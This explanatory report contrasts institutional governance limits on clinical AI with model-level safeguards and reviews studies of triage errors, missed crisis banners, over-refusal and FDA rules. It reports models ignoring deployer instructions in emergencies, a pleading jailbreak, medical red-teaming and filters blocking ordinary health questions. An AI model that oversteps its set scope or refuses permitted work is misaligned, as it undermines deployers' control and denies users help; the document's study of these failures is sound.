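# Governance boundaries for clinical AI systems and how they differ from model-level safety boundaries

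## How do an institution's limits on a clinical AI system differ from the model's own?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the program further on example conversations so that it answers questions and follows instructions. ChatGPT lets people use such a model through a chat window. Clinicians also encounter these models inside the electronic health record, the digital system they use to read and update patient records and place orders.

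One of the most visible clinical uses so far is ambient documentation, in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to edit and sign. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) describes how Epic, the market-leading supplier of electronic health records, has added this to its product with companies such as Abridge. Epic's own tool, Art, also drafts replies to patients' messages and searches the chart for details such as imaging that needs follow-up. Models can also take a history by questioning the patient, which researchers have tried in simulated consultations. Patil and colleagues put symptom assessment by a patient-facing system among the higher-risk uses.

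Other systems answer clinicians' questions, which is clinical decision support when the answer concerns a particular patient's care. According to HLTH's *OpenAI and Anthropic Spotlight Governance Risks as Generative AI Enters Healthcare* (2026), hospitals including Cedars-Sinai, Boston Children's and Memorial Sloan Kettering use OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare to bring medical evidence into clinical work. Elation Health, a smaller record vendor, has built Anthropic's Claude into its product and reports that physicians get answers 61% faster, but this figure does not measure whether the answers were right.

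The provider and the deployer both limit what a clinical AI system does. The provider is the company that builds and supplies the model, or a product based on it. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or company that uses the system with patients or staff. A **model-level safety boundary** limits what a model will say or do through its training, its standing instructions or the provider's filters. A **governance boundary** is a limit that an institution or regulator sets on who may use the system, where, for what purpose and under what supervision.

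### How a provider limits a model

The provider first puts the model through safety training, which teaches it to prefer some answers over others and to decline certain requests. A refusal is any response in which the model declines, wholly or in part, to answer or act.

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a description of the behaviour it trains towards, and issued the latest edition on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models which take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The new edition is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within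 them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

Underneath the values lies a ranking of instructions, which OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI (2025) set it out in the October 2025 edition:

- Root rules come only from OpenAI, and nobody else can override them.
- System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or for groups such as minors.
- Developer instructions come from the organisations that build on the model. A hospital or a record vendor is a developer in this sense.
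- User instructions come from the person typing.
- Guidelines are defaults that the context alone can displace.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions line by line and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged, though the root level now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on privacy and breaches of law. The new edition also deals more with context. A preference that the model infers from earlier conversations may never outrank an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains for software teams.

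The most relevant rule for medicine in the 2025 edition concerned what OpenAI calls regulated advice. On legal, medical and financial questions, the model should give the user information but not the definitive advice that a licensed professional would best give, and it should add a short disclaimer or a pointer to qualified help. OpenAI's example is a user who gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The approved answer explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure is a typical cause, lists what can bring it on, suggests standing up slowly, and describes when to see a doctor. OpenAI marks the bare diagnosis "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation.

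OpenAI made that rule a developer-level default, which developers can explicitly override. A hospital building a tool for its own doctors could therefore instruct the model to commit to an answer, and a model that followed the Spec would do so. Because the caution this rule produces in ChatGPT is a setting, a hospital cannot assume that a product configured by someone else will have it.

A published target also does not guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new edition or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it. No training process covers every situation that arises in use. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. Researchers have measured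 how often such safeguards fail on medical requests, and the failures are too common to ignore.

The next layer is standing instructions, which the provider or developer places ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A record vendor might instruct the model to draft a reply for a nurse to review, keep it under 150 words, and not recommend a dose. The deployer may well have chosen these instructions, but they are still a model-level boundary because they work only as far as the model follows them. If a hospital adds "do not recommend a dose", the model is less likely to recommend one but still can.

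Filters operate outside the model. An input filter screens a request before the model receives it, and an output filter screens the answer before anyone reads it. Either can block the text or send it elsewhere. OpenAI stresses that the Spec describes only the model, while the whole product also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. Filters can misclassify text, so one tuned to catch dosing instructions could block a correct draft as well as a dangerous one.

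Unlike the other layers, the provider's published rules for health uses address people. OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, also lists a ban on automating high-stakes decisions in medicine and other sensitive areas without human review.

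When OpenAI adopted the advice wording on 29 October 2025, posts spread online claiming that ChatGPT would no longer discuss medicine. OpenAI denied it, telling CTV News that "this is not a new change to our terms" (*OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*). Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's medical AI work, said the model had never been a replacement for expert advice and could still help people understand medical topics, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note for organisations that deploy these tools, treats the revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) treats disclaimers from Google and Anthropic the same way.

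The episode shows that a provider can rewrite its rule while the model goes on answering as before, so a hospital learns little from a usage policy about what the model will output. The hospital does learn that OpenAI's rule requires the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional, which the hospital must arrange because OpenAI has no means of supplying one. Only the deployer can decide which professional to involve, at what point, and with how much time to read the output.

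### What a governance boundary covers

"Governance boundary" is a descriptive phrase, not a settled legal term. Regulators and hospitals use narrower terms, such as "intended use", meaning the written statement of the purpose, users, patients and setting for which a system is meant. The broader phrase is useful because it covers everything that people decide about a system from outside it.

Writers on medical AI make much the same distinction. In *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang and Xu (2026) separate model-level properties, such as accuracy and bias, from governance conditions, such as accountability and oversight. For governance, they call for structured human review, escalation (the system hands a case to a clinician under a stated rule), and an audit trail (a record of what the model produced and what the clinician changed). Their paper is conceptual,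 and they did not test these measures. Patil and colleagues add that risk depends on both the stakes of the task and the system's autonomy, meaning how much it may do without human action, from drafting text that a clinician must approve to placing orders by itself.

The main reason to keep the two boundaries separate is that a model has little information about the system around it. OpenAI says that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and can rarely tell "what safeguards exist outside the model". According to the 2025 Spec, a model in software built on OpenAI's models cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or what that user will see of its output. In a hospital, this means that a model drafting a reply cannot tell whether a nurse will read it.

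| | Model-level safety boundary | Governance boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | The provider, through training, filters and defaults; the developer or deployer, through standing instructions | The hospital or clinic, within the law and the provider's terms |
| What it covers | One output or action at a time | The whole use: which patients, staff and tasks, and what happens to the output afterwards |
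| What information it can draw on | The current interaction, plus any records that the software passes to the model | Staffing, local protocols, past incidents, the rest of the patient's care |
| How it takes effect | The model declines or softens its answer; a filter blocks it | Access rights, routing rules, required signatures, hard stops |
| What counts as evidence that it works | Tests of outputs against prepared scenarios | Results in use: whether staff kept to the rule, how long urgent cases waited, what harm reached patients |
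| Who may change it | The provider, possibly without asking the hospital; the developer, for defaults and standing instructions | The hospital's responsible managers or committee; regulators, for legal requirements |
| Who answers for failure | The provider in principle, though its terms push part of the burden onto users | The institution, and the clinician who signs |

A hard stop is a technical block outside the model that prevents an action regardless of what the model outputs. It resembles a filter but does not need to analyze any text. For example, drafting software that has no permission to send messages cannot send one, even if the model outputs an instruction to do so.

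The evidence also differs. Patil and colleagues separate offline testing, which shows whether a model's outputs are plausible, from workflow testing, which compares clinicians using the system with usual care on management decisions, time to escalation, patients' understanding and adverse events. Workflow testing has to continue after launch because performance can drift as patients, uses or the model change. They want both kinds of evidence before a hospital or regulator lets a system do more on its own. Good offline scores do not replace the other evidence, which includes local validation, meaning tests on the hospital's own patients, records and workflow before anyone relies on the system.

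Accountability is less clear in practice than a table suggests. Yang and Xu point out that clinicians remain legally and ethically accountable for care, while a drafted summary or explanation can hide where its content came from and how uncertain it is. Adam de la Zerda, chief executive of the diagnostics company Visby Medical, told reporters that the real problem is "the decoupling of certainty from accountability". In the same HLTH report, hospital boards are advised to settle who is accountable for AI-influenced decisions, and to consider keeping the tools out of some clinical areas until their accuracy is better understood.

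Better models should make this distinction matter somewhat less. OpenAI's 2026 Spec gives the example of a software agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user first when the bank details have changed. A clinical assistant could likewise stop at a dose that does not match the record. A model with access to the whole chart will also have to guess less. But some of the information it needs is not in any chart, and it also cannot commit the hospital to having a nurse on duty on Saturday. Yang and Xu further argue that even a highly accurate system can leave it unclear who wrote a message, who endorsed it and who is liable for it.

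### An example: the missed dose

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft replies to messages patients send through its website. At six on a Friday evening, a patient writes that she forgot yesterday's blood thinner, without naming the drug. Her next tablet is due at nine, and she asks whether to take two. Blood thinners reduce clotting, so taking too little raises the risk of a clot, and taking too much raises the risk of bleeding.

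From this text alone, a model can classify the message as a dosing question and identify what is missing: the drug, the usual dose, the reason for the treatment, and any sign of bleeding. It can then draft a reply asking for those details. It can also refuse, or it can give general information about missed doses and recommend contacting a clinician, which is roughly what OpenAI's 2025 default calls for. That last reply makes sense in a public chatbot, but in the hospital's inbox it tells the patient to contact the clinicians she has just contacted.

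The hospital might therefore override the default by giving the assistant access to the patient's medication list and instructing it to write a direct answer for a nurse to check. The draft will probably be more useful, but it will also be more dangerous if the nurse does not check it, and the model has no way to confirm that the check happens. The medication list may also be out of date, since another clinic could have changed her dose last week or she may already have taken the second tablet while waiting.

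The hospital still has to decide the rest, starting with whether such a message should go to the assistant at all. Patil and colleagues class inbox drafting as a lower-risk use, provided a clinician reviews the text, and medication dosing as a higher-risk one. Replying to this message involves both. A hospital that approves "message drafting" as a single low-risk task has also allowed dosing questions without considering them, which is one reason to put the scope in writing. It could instead send every message about a dose straight to a nurse or pharmacist, with no draft attached. The hospital would then need a way to recognise such messages and would have to check how many it misses.

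If the hospital allows the assistant to draft a reply, it must decide who signs it. A nurse may answer under a protocol, or the question may have to go to a pharmacist or the prescriber. Whoever signs has to actually read the draft, since people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). The hospital can withhold the assistant's permission to send to make sure that no reply goes out unsigned.

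The patient has only three hours, so even a faultless draft is no use to her if a nurse doesn't open it until Monday morning. The model can label the message urgent, but the hospital must have someone on duty to act on that label, a deadline for doing so, and a backup if that person does not respond. The hospital might require a nurse to see every dosing question within an hour, including in the evening. If it cannot staff that, it should tell patients before they write that the inbox is the wrong place for such questions and give them a number to call.

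The model-level and governance boundaries can fail separately. If the model drafts an instruction to take both tablets, which is wrong for this patient, and the nurse catches the error and phones the patient, the model-level boundary has failed but the governance boundary has held. If the model instead drafts a careful reply asking which drug the patient takes, and nobody opens it all weekend, the governance boundary has failed, even though an offline test would mark the draft as a success.

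She might also skip the hospital and ask ChatGPT at home. Patil and colleagues note that much real-world medical use of language models now happens this way, where institutional governance does not fully reach. That conversation involves no nurse or deadline, the only limits are those OpenAI has built in, and "contact your clinician" is again sound advice.

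## How well do a model's own safeguards hold in medical use?

The provider's safeguards matter in a hospital as well as at home, since each error they stop is one fewer for a nurse or doctor to catch. Several teams have measured how well these safeguards work, but most of the results describe model versions that the companies have since replaced, because models change faster than journals publish.

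### Emergencies and crisis alerts

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its product for consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as blood tests. Three physicians set the right level of urgency for each of the 60 cases, on a four-step scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The team then gave the product every case under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had given a misleading opinion, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. All 960 responses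 came from GPT-5 mini, a small model.

In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the product recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Advice that is less urgent than the case requires is called under-triage. The product also told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor.

The 64 emergency responses came from just four cases, covering two conditions. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The other five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The team also tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. The model seems to have recognised textbook emergencies and missed those still developing. One asthma answer described the patient's raised carbon dioxide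 as an early warning of failing breathing, then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

ChatGPT Health also has a filter that is supposed to show a crisis line banner when a user mentions suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 14 versions of seven cases. The banner appeared for four versions but never in the 160 responses to the other ten. In one case, the patient reported thoughts of an overdose. The banner appeared all 16 times when the message contained only that history, but never when normal blood results were added. In both versions, the model advised the patient to see someone within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had accepted as reasonable, so in this case the filter failed separately from the model. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes missing alerts for users with specific plans for self-harm,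 which goes slightly further than the paper, whose cases mention a method but not a plan.

The 52% figure has drawn the most criticism. An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access. The test allowed no follow-up questions and required the model to pick one of four letters, even if it would normally ask for more information.

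Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much that format matters. They ran the original cases, in their basic version, through six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the medical facts the same and changed only the wording and the form of the answer. On the four emergency cases, under-triage varied threefold:

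| How the question and answer were framed | Emergency answers rated as under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Original wording without the answer rules, answer in prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer in prose | 50% |
| The same rewrite, answer as a letter | 21% |

Every miss on the rewritten cases in prose was advice to see a doctor the same day, often with a conditional instruction, such as to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading is high. The two language models that graded the answers put this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. A physician who reviewed a sample of answers also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately.

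This retest also has gaps. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not use ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, and they left out the versions with misleading opinions from friends. A conditional plan also protects only a patient who can carry it out. Still, 52% is not a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because it covers two conditions, one small model and one answer format in a single week of January. The banner results are more reliable because a banner either appears or does not, and nobody had to convert a prose answer into a letter.

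The format effect also matters to hospitals because software that routes patients usually needs a category from the model, and a product that asks for one may behave quite differently from the same model in a chat window. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with a newly written asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers and in none of 25 letter answers. On the rewritten Mount Sinai cases, however, letter answers did better than prose answers. A hospital could find out whether asking for a category helps or hurts only by testing the finished product.

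In a newer study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to three consumer chatbots in July 2026. The chatbots answered in free text instead of having to pick a letter, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Of the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The team deliberately included many dangerous cases, so these rates do not predict ordinary use, and newer models have come out since July. The rates do suggest that the problem was smaller by the summer, at least for the best of the three, but had not gone away. When the team asked each question a second time, even ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent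 advice only 94% of the time.

### What happens when patients do the typing

All of these tests gave the model a fairly complete description of the illness, but patients may leave out the detail that matters. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a scenario as if it were happening to them, then chose a service, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each consulted one model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

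Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right service in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 45%. The control group chose the right service just as often and named relevant conditions more often.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the team read closely, the participant's first message included only some of the relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations or slightly more, but participants often left it out of their final answer. When two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

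Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, a common and inexpensive way to test chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and how well they did on a scenario did not predict how well people would do on it. A hospital that tests a patient-facing tool only with simulated patients will probably overestimate its safety.

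The experiment ran between August and October 2024, so the models it tested are now very old. Its participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to play a part, without the fear or pain that might make a patient read more or less carefully. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but left open whether users would benefit. The early-2026 models in Fraile Navarro's retest give some reason for hope, because they asked the patient at least one question in 37% of their prose answers. Good questions could draw out some of the information people omit, and repeating Bean's experiment with such models would show how much.

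In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, concludes from the Bean and Ramaswamy studies that the accuracy of a model's advice depends heavily on the information it receives. Ranji adds that a large part of clinical training is learning to diagnose from a patient's incomplete account.

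### Telling a model to stay in its role

In a clinic, the deployer can use standing instructions to limit what a model does. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether such instructions work. The limits it tested came from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, under which software that directs a clinician's decision, instead of informing it, can count as a medical device. No language model had FDA authorisation to direct clinicians' decisions.

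The detailed figures come from the 2024 preprint *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. Researchers told the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3 that they were decision-support tools in a doctor's office without FDA authorisation. The instructions barred the models from giving specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in an emergency. The researchers then asked about preventive care, and after that about an emergency such as cardiac arrest, sepsis or an opioid overdose. They ran each of five scenarios five times per model.

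Both models kept to the rule in their final answers on preventive care. Llama 3 sometimes showed forbidden advice and then replaced it with an apology, as though a filter had caught the text only after the user could read it. In the emergencies, GPT-4 broke the rule in every response and Llama 3 in 52%, even without a jailbreak, which is a message designed to get around a model's restrictions. The team also tried a jailbreak in which the user pleaded that they were "just an intern" who did not know what to do. The models broke the rule less often in that test, GPT-4 in 80% of responses and Llama 3 in 36%.

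Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That fits GPT-4's suggestions of adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction and naloxone, which reverses opioids, for an overdose. It is harder to reconcile with the preprint's examples from Llama 3, which list aspirin for the allergic reaction, the overdose and a stroke. But the main problem was scope, since GPT-4 gave sensible help that it had been instructed not to give.

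Many people would want a model to give such advice when someone has stopped breathing, and a test that counts it as a failure measures obedience more than safety. The team also seems to have typed the instructions into an ordinary chat, where they carry only a user's authority. A hospital building its own product could place them at the developer level, and models from late 2026 may well follow them more reliably. At the time, however, the models overstepped even after the team added examples of acceptable answers, Weissman said in an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. He said it was very hard to keep a model to the one use a regulator has approved.

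A hospital that needs an output never to reach a patient should therefore rely on a hard stop and not on an instruction.

### Adversarial tests and missing advice

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail before it goes into use. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) red-teamed eleven models on 690 medical scenarios, many of them altered to include contradictions, missing context or changed demographics. The models' average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.97 but scored zero on at least one scenario. A hospital that relied on such an average could miss a complete failure that leads to a patient's death.

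The authors all work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, and GPT-5 graded the answers, including its own. Clinicians checked about a tenth of the grades, including all the high-risk cases. They found that GPT-5 had graded answers too highly when they sounded kind but left out a safety step, sometimes in cases of chest pain or suicidal thoughts. The same error is likely when other evaluations use one model to check another.

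Training aimed at medical safety has had a modest effect so far. In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained a Chinese medical model on examples reviewed by 160 physicians, then attacked it with harmful requests. The model produced about 3 to 5% fewer unsafe outputs than the general model it was built on.

Harmful requests are also only a small part of the danger, because most clinicians who use these tools ask in good faith. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 general and medical models and four clinical search tools on 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated more than 4,000 possible actions for benefit and harm. In testing that ran into June 2026, potentially severe errors appeared in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of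 cases, so even the weakest system was better than no advice.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a test the model should have recommended but didn't. Refusals and filters can do very little about these. A filter can block a dangerous dose because the dose appears in the text, but an answer that omits an urgent scan contains nothing to block. To notice the omission, the checker would have to work out the right treatment itself. A second model might do that, and Wu and colleagues found that teams of models performed better than single ones. But the second model would then be giving another medical opinion, with its own errors, rather than acting as a safety filter in the usual sense.

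### Refusing safe questions

A model can also fail by refusing a question it should answer, though this has become rare on ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026), a test in nine languages, found outright refusals in 0.06% of GPT-5.4's answers and none of Gemini 3 Flash's. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44%, mostly in Swahili and Zulu. These counts include only answers with no useful content, so they would not include a vague reply that refers a doctor to "a healthcare professional".

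Models refuse harmless requests much more often in other settings. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmless instructions for a robot that assists patients. The models refused 11.9% of them on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Most of the models with the best safety records did not refuse unusually often, so a model can be safe without refusing more harmless instructions.

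Filters can be less precise than trained refusals. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and passed them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5 on 500 common health questions in the four days before Anthropic suspended access. The filter diverted 48.6% of them, although Anthropic had said it affected fewer than 5% of sessions across all uses. Another 21 answers stopped partway, which may be worse than diversion because the missing text could have included a warning.

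The filter appears to have responded more to the words in a question than to any risk in it. It diverted 89% of questions about cancer but only one of 55 about diagnosis or treatment. It let through "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?" but diverted the same question about low blood pressure. A patient who asks whether people survive ovarian cancer poses no biological threat, but the question uses some of the vocabulary of biology.

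Diverted requests were not necessarily refused. Adiniaev and colleagues did not record whether Opus 4.8 answered them, and it may have answered well. Anthropic also changed the safeguards when it brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, so the 48.6% figure applies only to the June version. The episode is still a warning for hospitals, because a filter designed to stop weapons research can disrupt an oncology service.

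### Why one refusal policy cannot suit everyone

A toxicologist treating an overdose and an anonymous user at night could ask a model, in identical words, how much of a common painkiller would be fatal. The toxicologist may need the figure at once to decide on an antidote, while the anonymous user may be thinking about suicide.

Whether the model should refuse depends on who is likely to be asking. Let *p* be the share of askers who are at risk, *H* the harm from answering one of them, and *B* the benefit from answering anyone else. Refusing is the better policy when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, the model should refuse when more than about one asker in a thousand is at risk. It should therefore refuse anonymous users if one in 200 of them is at risk, but answer staff logged in at a poisons unit if only one in 100,000 is. These numbers are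 invented, but any single threshold across both groups will be wrong for one of them.

Instead of refusing, a model can give the anonymous user a crisis line, ask whether they are safe and explain that any overdose needs urgent care, without stating a figure. That reply would be good for a member of the public but useless to the toxicologist. Test designers have begun to take the asker into account. The benchmark *MedRiskEval* (2025), for example, includes risky questions written as patients would ask them.

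A developer can tell the model that every user is a clinician, but this is true only if the hospital controls who can log in, closes the accounts of people who leave, and stops visitors from using an unlocked ward computer. The right refusal policy for a toxicologist therefore depends on access controls that only the hospital can maintain.

### Would better models make institutional limits unnecessary?

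Much of the evidence so far comes from models that were weaker than today's, so hospital rules might be only a temporary fix. In Feier's scenarios, average scores rose from 0.89 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for GPT-5. Human checks could also make care worse if a model gives better advice than the doctor checking it. In a randomised trial within the NOHARM project, 101 US doctors did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions.

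That argument is mostly right for errors of capability, where the model has the information it needs and still gets the answer wrong, for example by miscalculating a dose or missing ketoacidosis that blood results clearly show. In Fraile Navarro's retest, all six models sent the ketoacidosis patient with blood results to the emergency department every time, in every format. A hospital that keeps a restriction only because a 2024 model made such mistakes should test a current model and be ready to drop the restriction.

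Other errors come from missing information. A model may recommend the antibiotic that national guidelines prefer even though the hospital's list of approved drugs (its formulary) restricts it because local bacteria have become resistant. It may advise a patient to come in for a blood test this afternoon when the laboratory closes at noon. More medical skill would not supply either fact, but a very good model would at least request the missing information or flag the uncertainty, which would prevent some of these errors. Wu and colleagues note that the right decision also depends on the patient's preferences and tolerance for uncertainty, and on the constraints of the health system.

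Connecting the model to the health record helps, because it can then look up allergies, kidney function and current prescriptions. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of 31 studies, describes three in which errors fell markedly once researchers supplied complete clinical data or an outside knowledge source. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial of a model that read clinicians' notes and raised alerts, experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

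More data can also mislead a model. In the Mount Sinai test, adding findings such as blood results and vital signs raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%. Yet all five of the ketoacidosis misses came from the version with blood results, and adding normal results made the crisis banner disappear. It is unclear whether newer models still do this, so a hospital should test its tool with the patient record connected.

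The hospital could also connect the formulary, the staff rota and the login system, giving the model most of the information a new doctor learns in the first month. The argument from missing information would then be much weaker, but the hospital would have to decide which data the model may see and keep the rota correct. The record would also still lack anything nobody had entered, including what the patient had not told anyone.

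No amount of skill or information confers authority. A doctor may prescribe because a licensing body has given permission, which it can withdraw, and a surgeon may operate because the patient has consented. When something goes wrong, a person or an institution has to answer for it. Even if a model could explain the risks of an operation more clearly than the surgeon and correctly predict that the patient would agree, the surgeon would still have to ask for the patient's consent.

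A model could also hold such authority. A legislature could permit it to renew certain prescriptions, and a hospital could let it send certain replies without review. The best reason to do so would be good evidence that the model performs well. Someone would still have to specify which prescriptions and patients are covered, and decide who is liable if the model renews the wrong prescription.

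## What does the law require before a clinical AI system is used?

The legal status of a clinical AI system depends mostly on its intended use, and much less on what its model can do. US law defines a medical device as a product intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The same language model is therefore a device if a company sells it for detecting sepsis, but not if the company sells it for drafting insurance letters. In Weissman's experiment, GPT-4 gave emergency treatment advice of the kind a device might give, but that alone did not determine its legal status.

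A company cannot settle whether its product is a medical device with a disclaimer. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, explains that the FDA may also consider how the company designed the product and how customers use it. The article argues that people will predictably ask ChatGPT Health what is wrong with them, so selling it without safeguards against such questions is evidence that OpenAI intends this use. On this argument, a provider that trained its model to refuse diagnostic questions would strengthen its legal position but make the product less useful. The FDA has so far not regulated ChatGPT Health as a device.

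### Which decision support is exempt in the United States

In 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support out of the device definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. The software must meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets with dozens of examples:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
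2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Medical software that fails any of these criteria remains a device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. Many current models accept images, which makes the first criterion easy to fail. A model that summarises a radiologist's written findings can qualify, but one that examines the scan cannot. A phone photo of a rash also counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose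 monitor is a pattern.

The FDA revised its interpretation on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment, and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the agency treated a single specific recommendation as a directive, which fails the third criterion, so developers had a reason to list several options even when only one made sense. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

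Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that such software still fails the third criterion, so the FDA could withdraw its leniency later. The law firm Covington adds that the agency has not explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. That is a particular problem for language models, because they will answer almost any question and their developers cannot review every question in advance.

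The FDA kept its position on urgent decisions but now bases it mostly on the fourth criterion. A clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation, and automation bias gets worse under time pressure. The FDA will therefore not regulate a tool that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but will regulate one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It has not said where between these two cases a decision becomes time-critical.

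The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper on automation bias. That paper is weak evidence, but a doctor who can decide quickly may not be able to check a machine's reasoning as quickly.

To meet the fourth criterion, a developer should describe the software's purpose, inputs, general method, data and validation in plain language. The output should also identify missing patient information. The 2026 edition recommends less technical detail than before and warns against overloading the clinician.

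Language models may still have difficulty meeting this requirement because, although a model can cite a guideline for the clinician to check, the explanation it writes may not reflect how it reached its answer. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that ranks depression treatments using clinical studies counts as a device because it neither supplies the full study reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient. A chatbot that ranked antidepressants without citing sources would seem to fail for the same reason, but the guidance mentions AI only in passing and gives no example of a chatbot.

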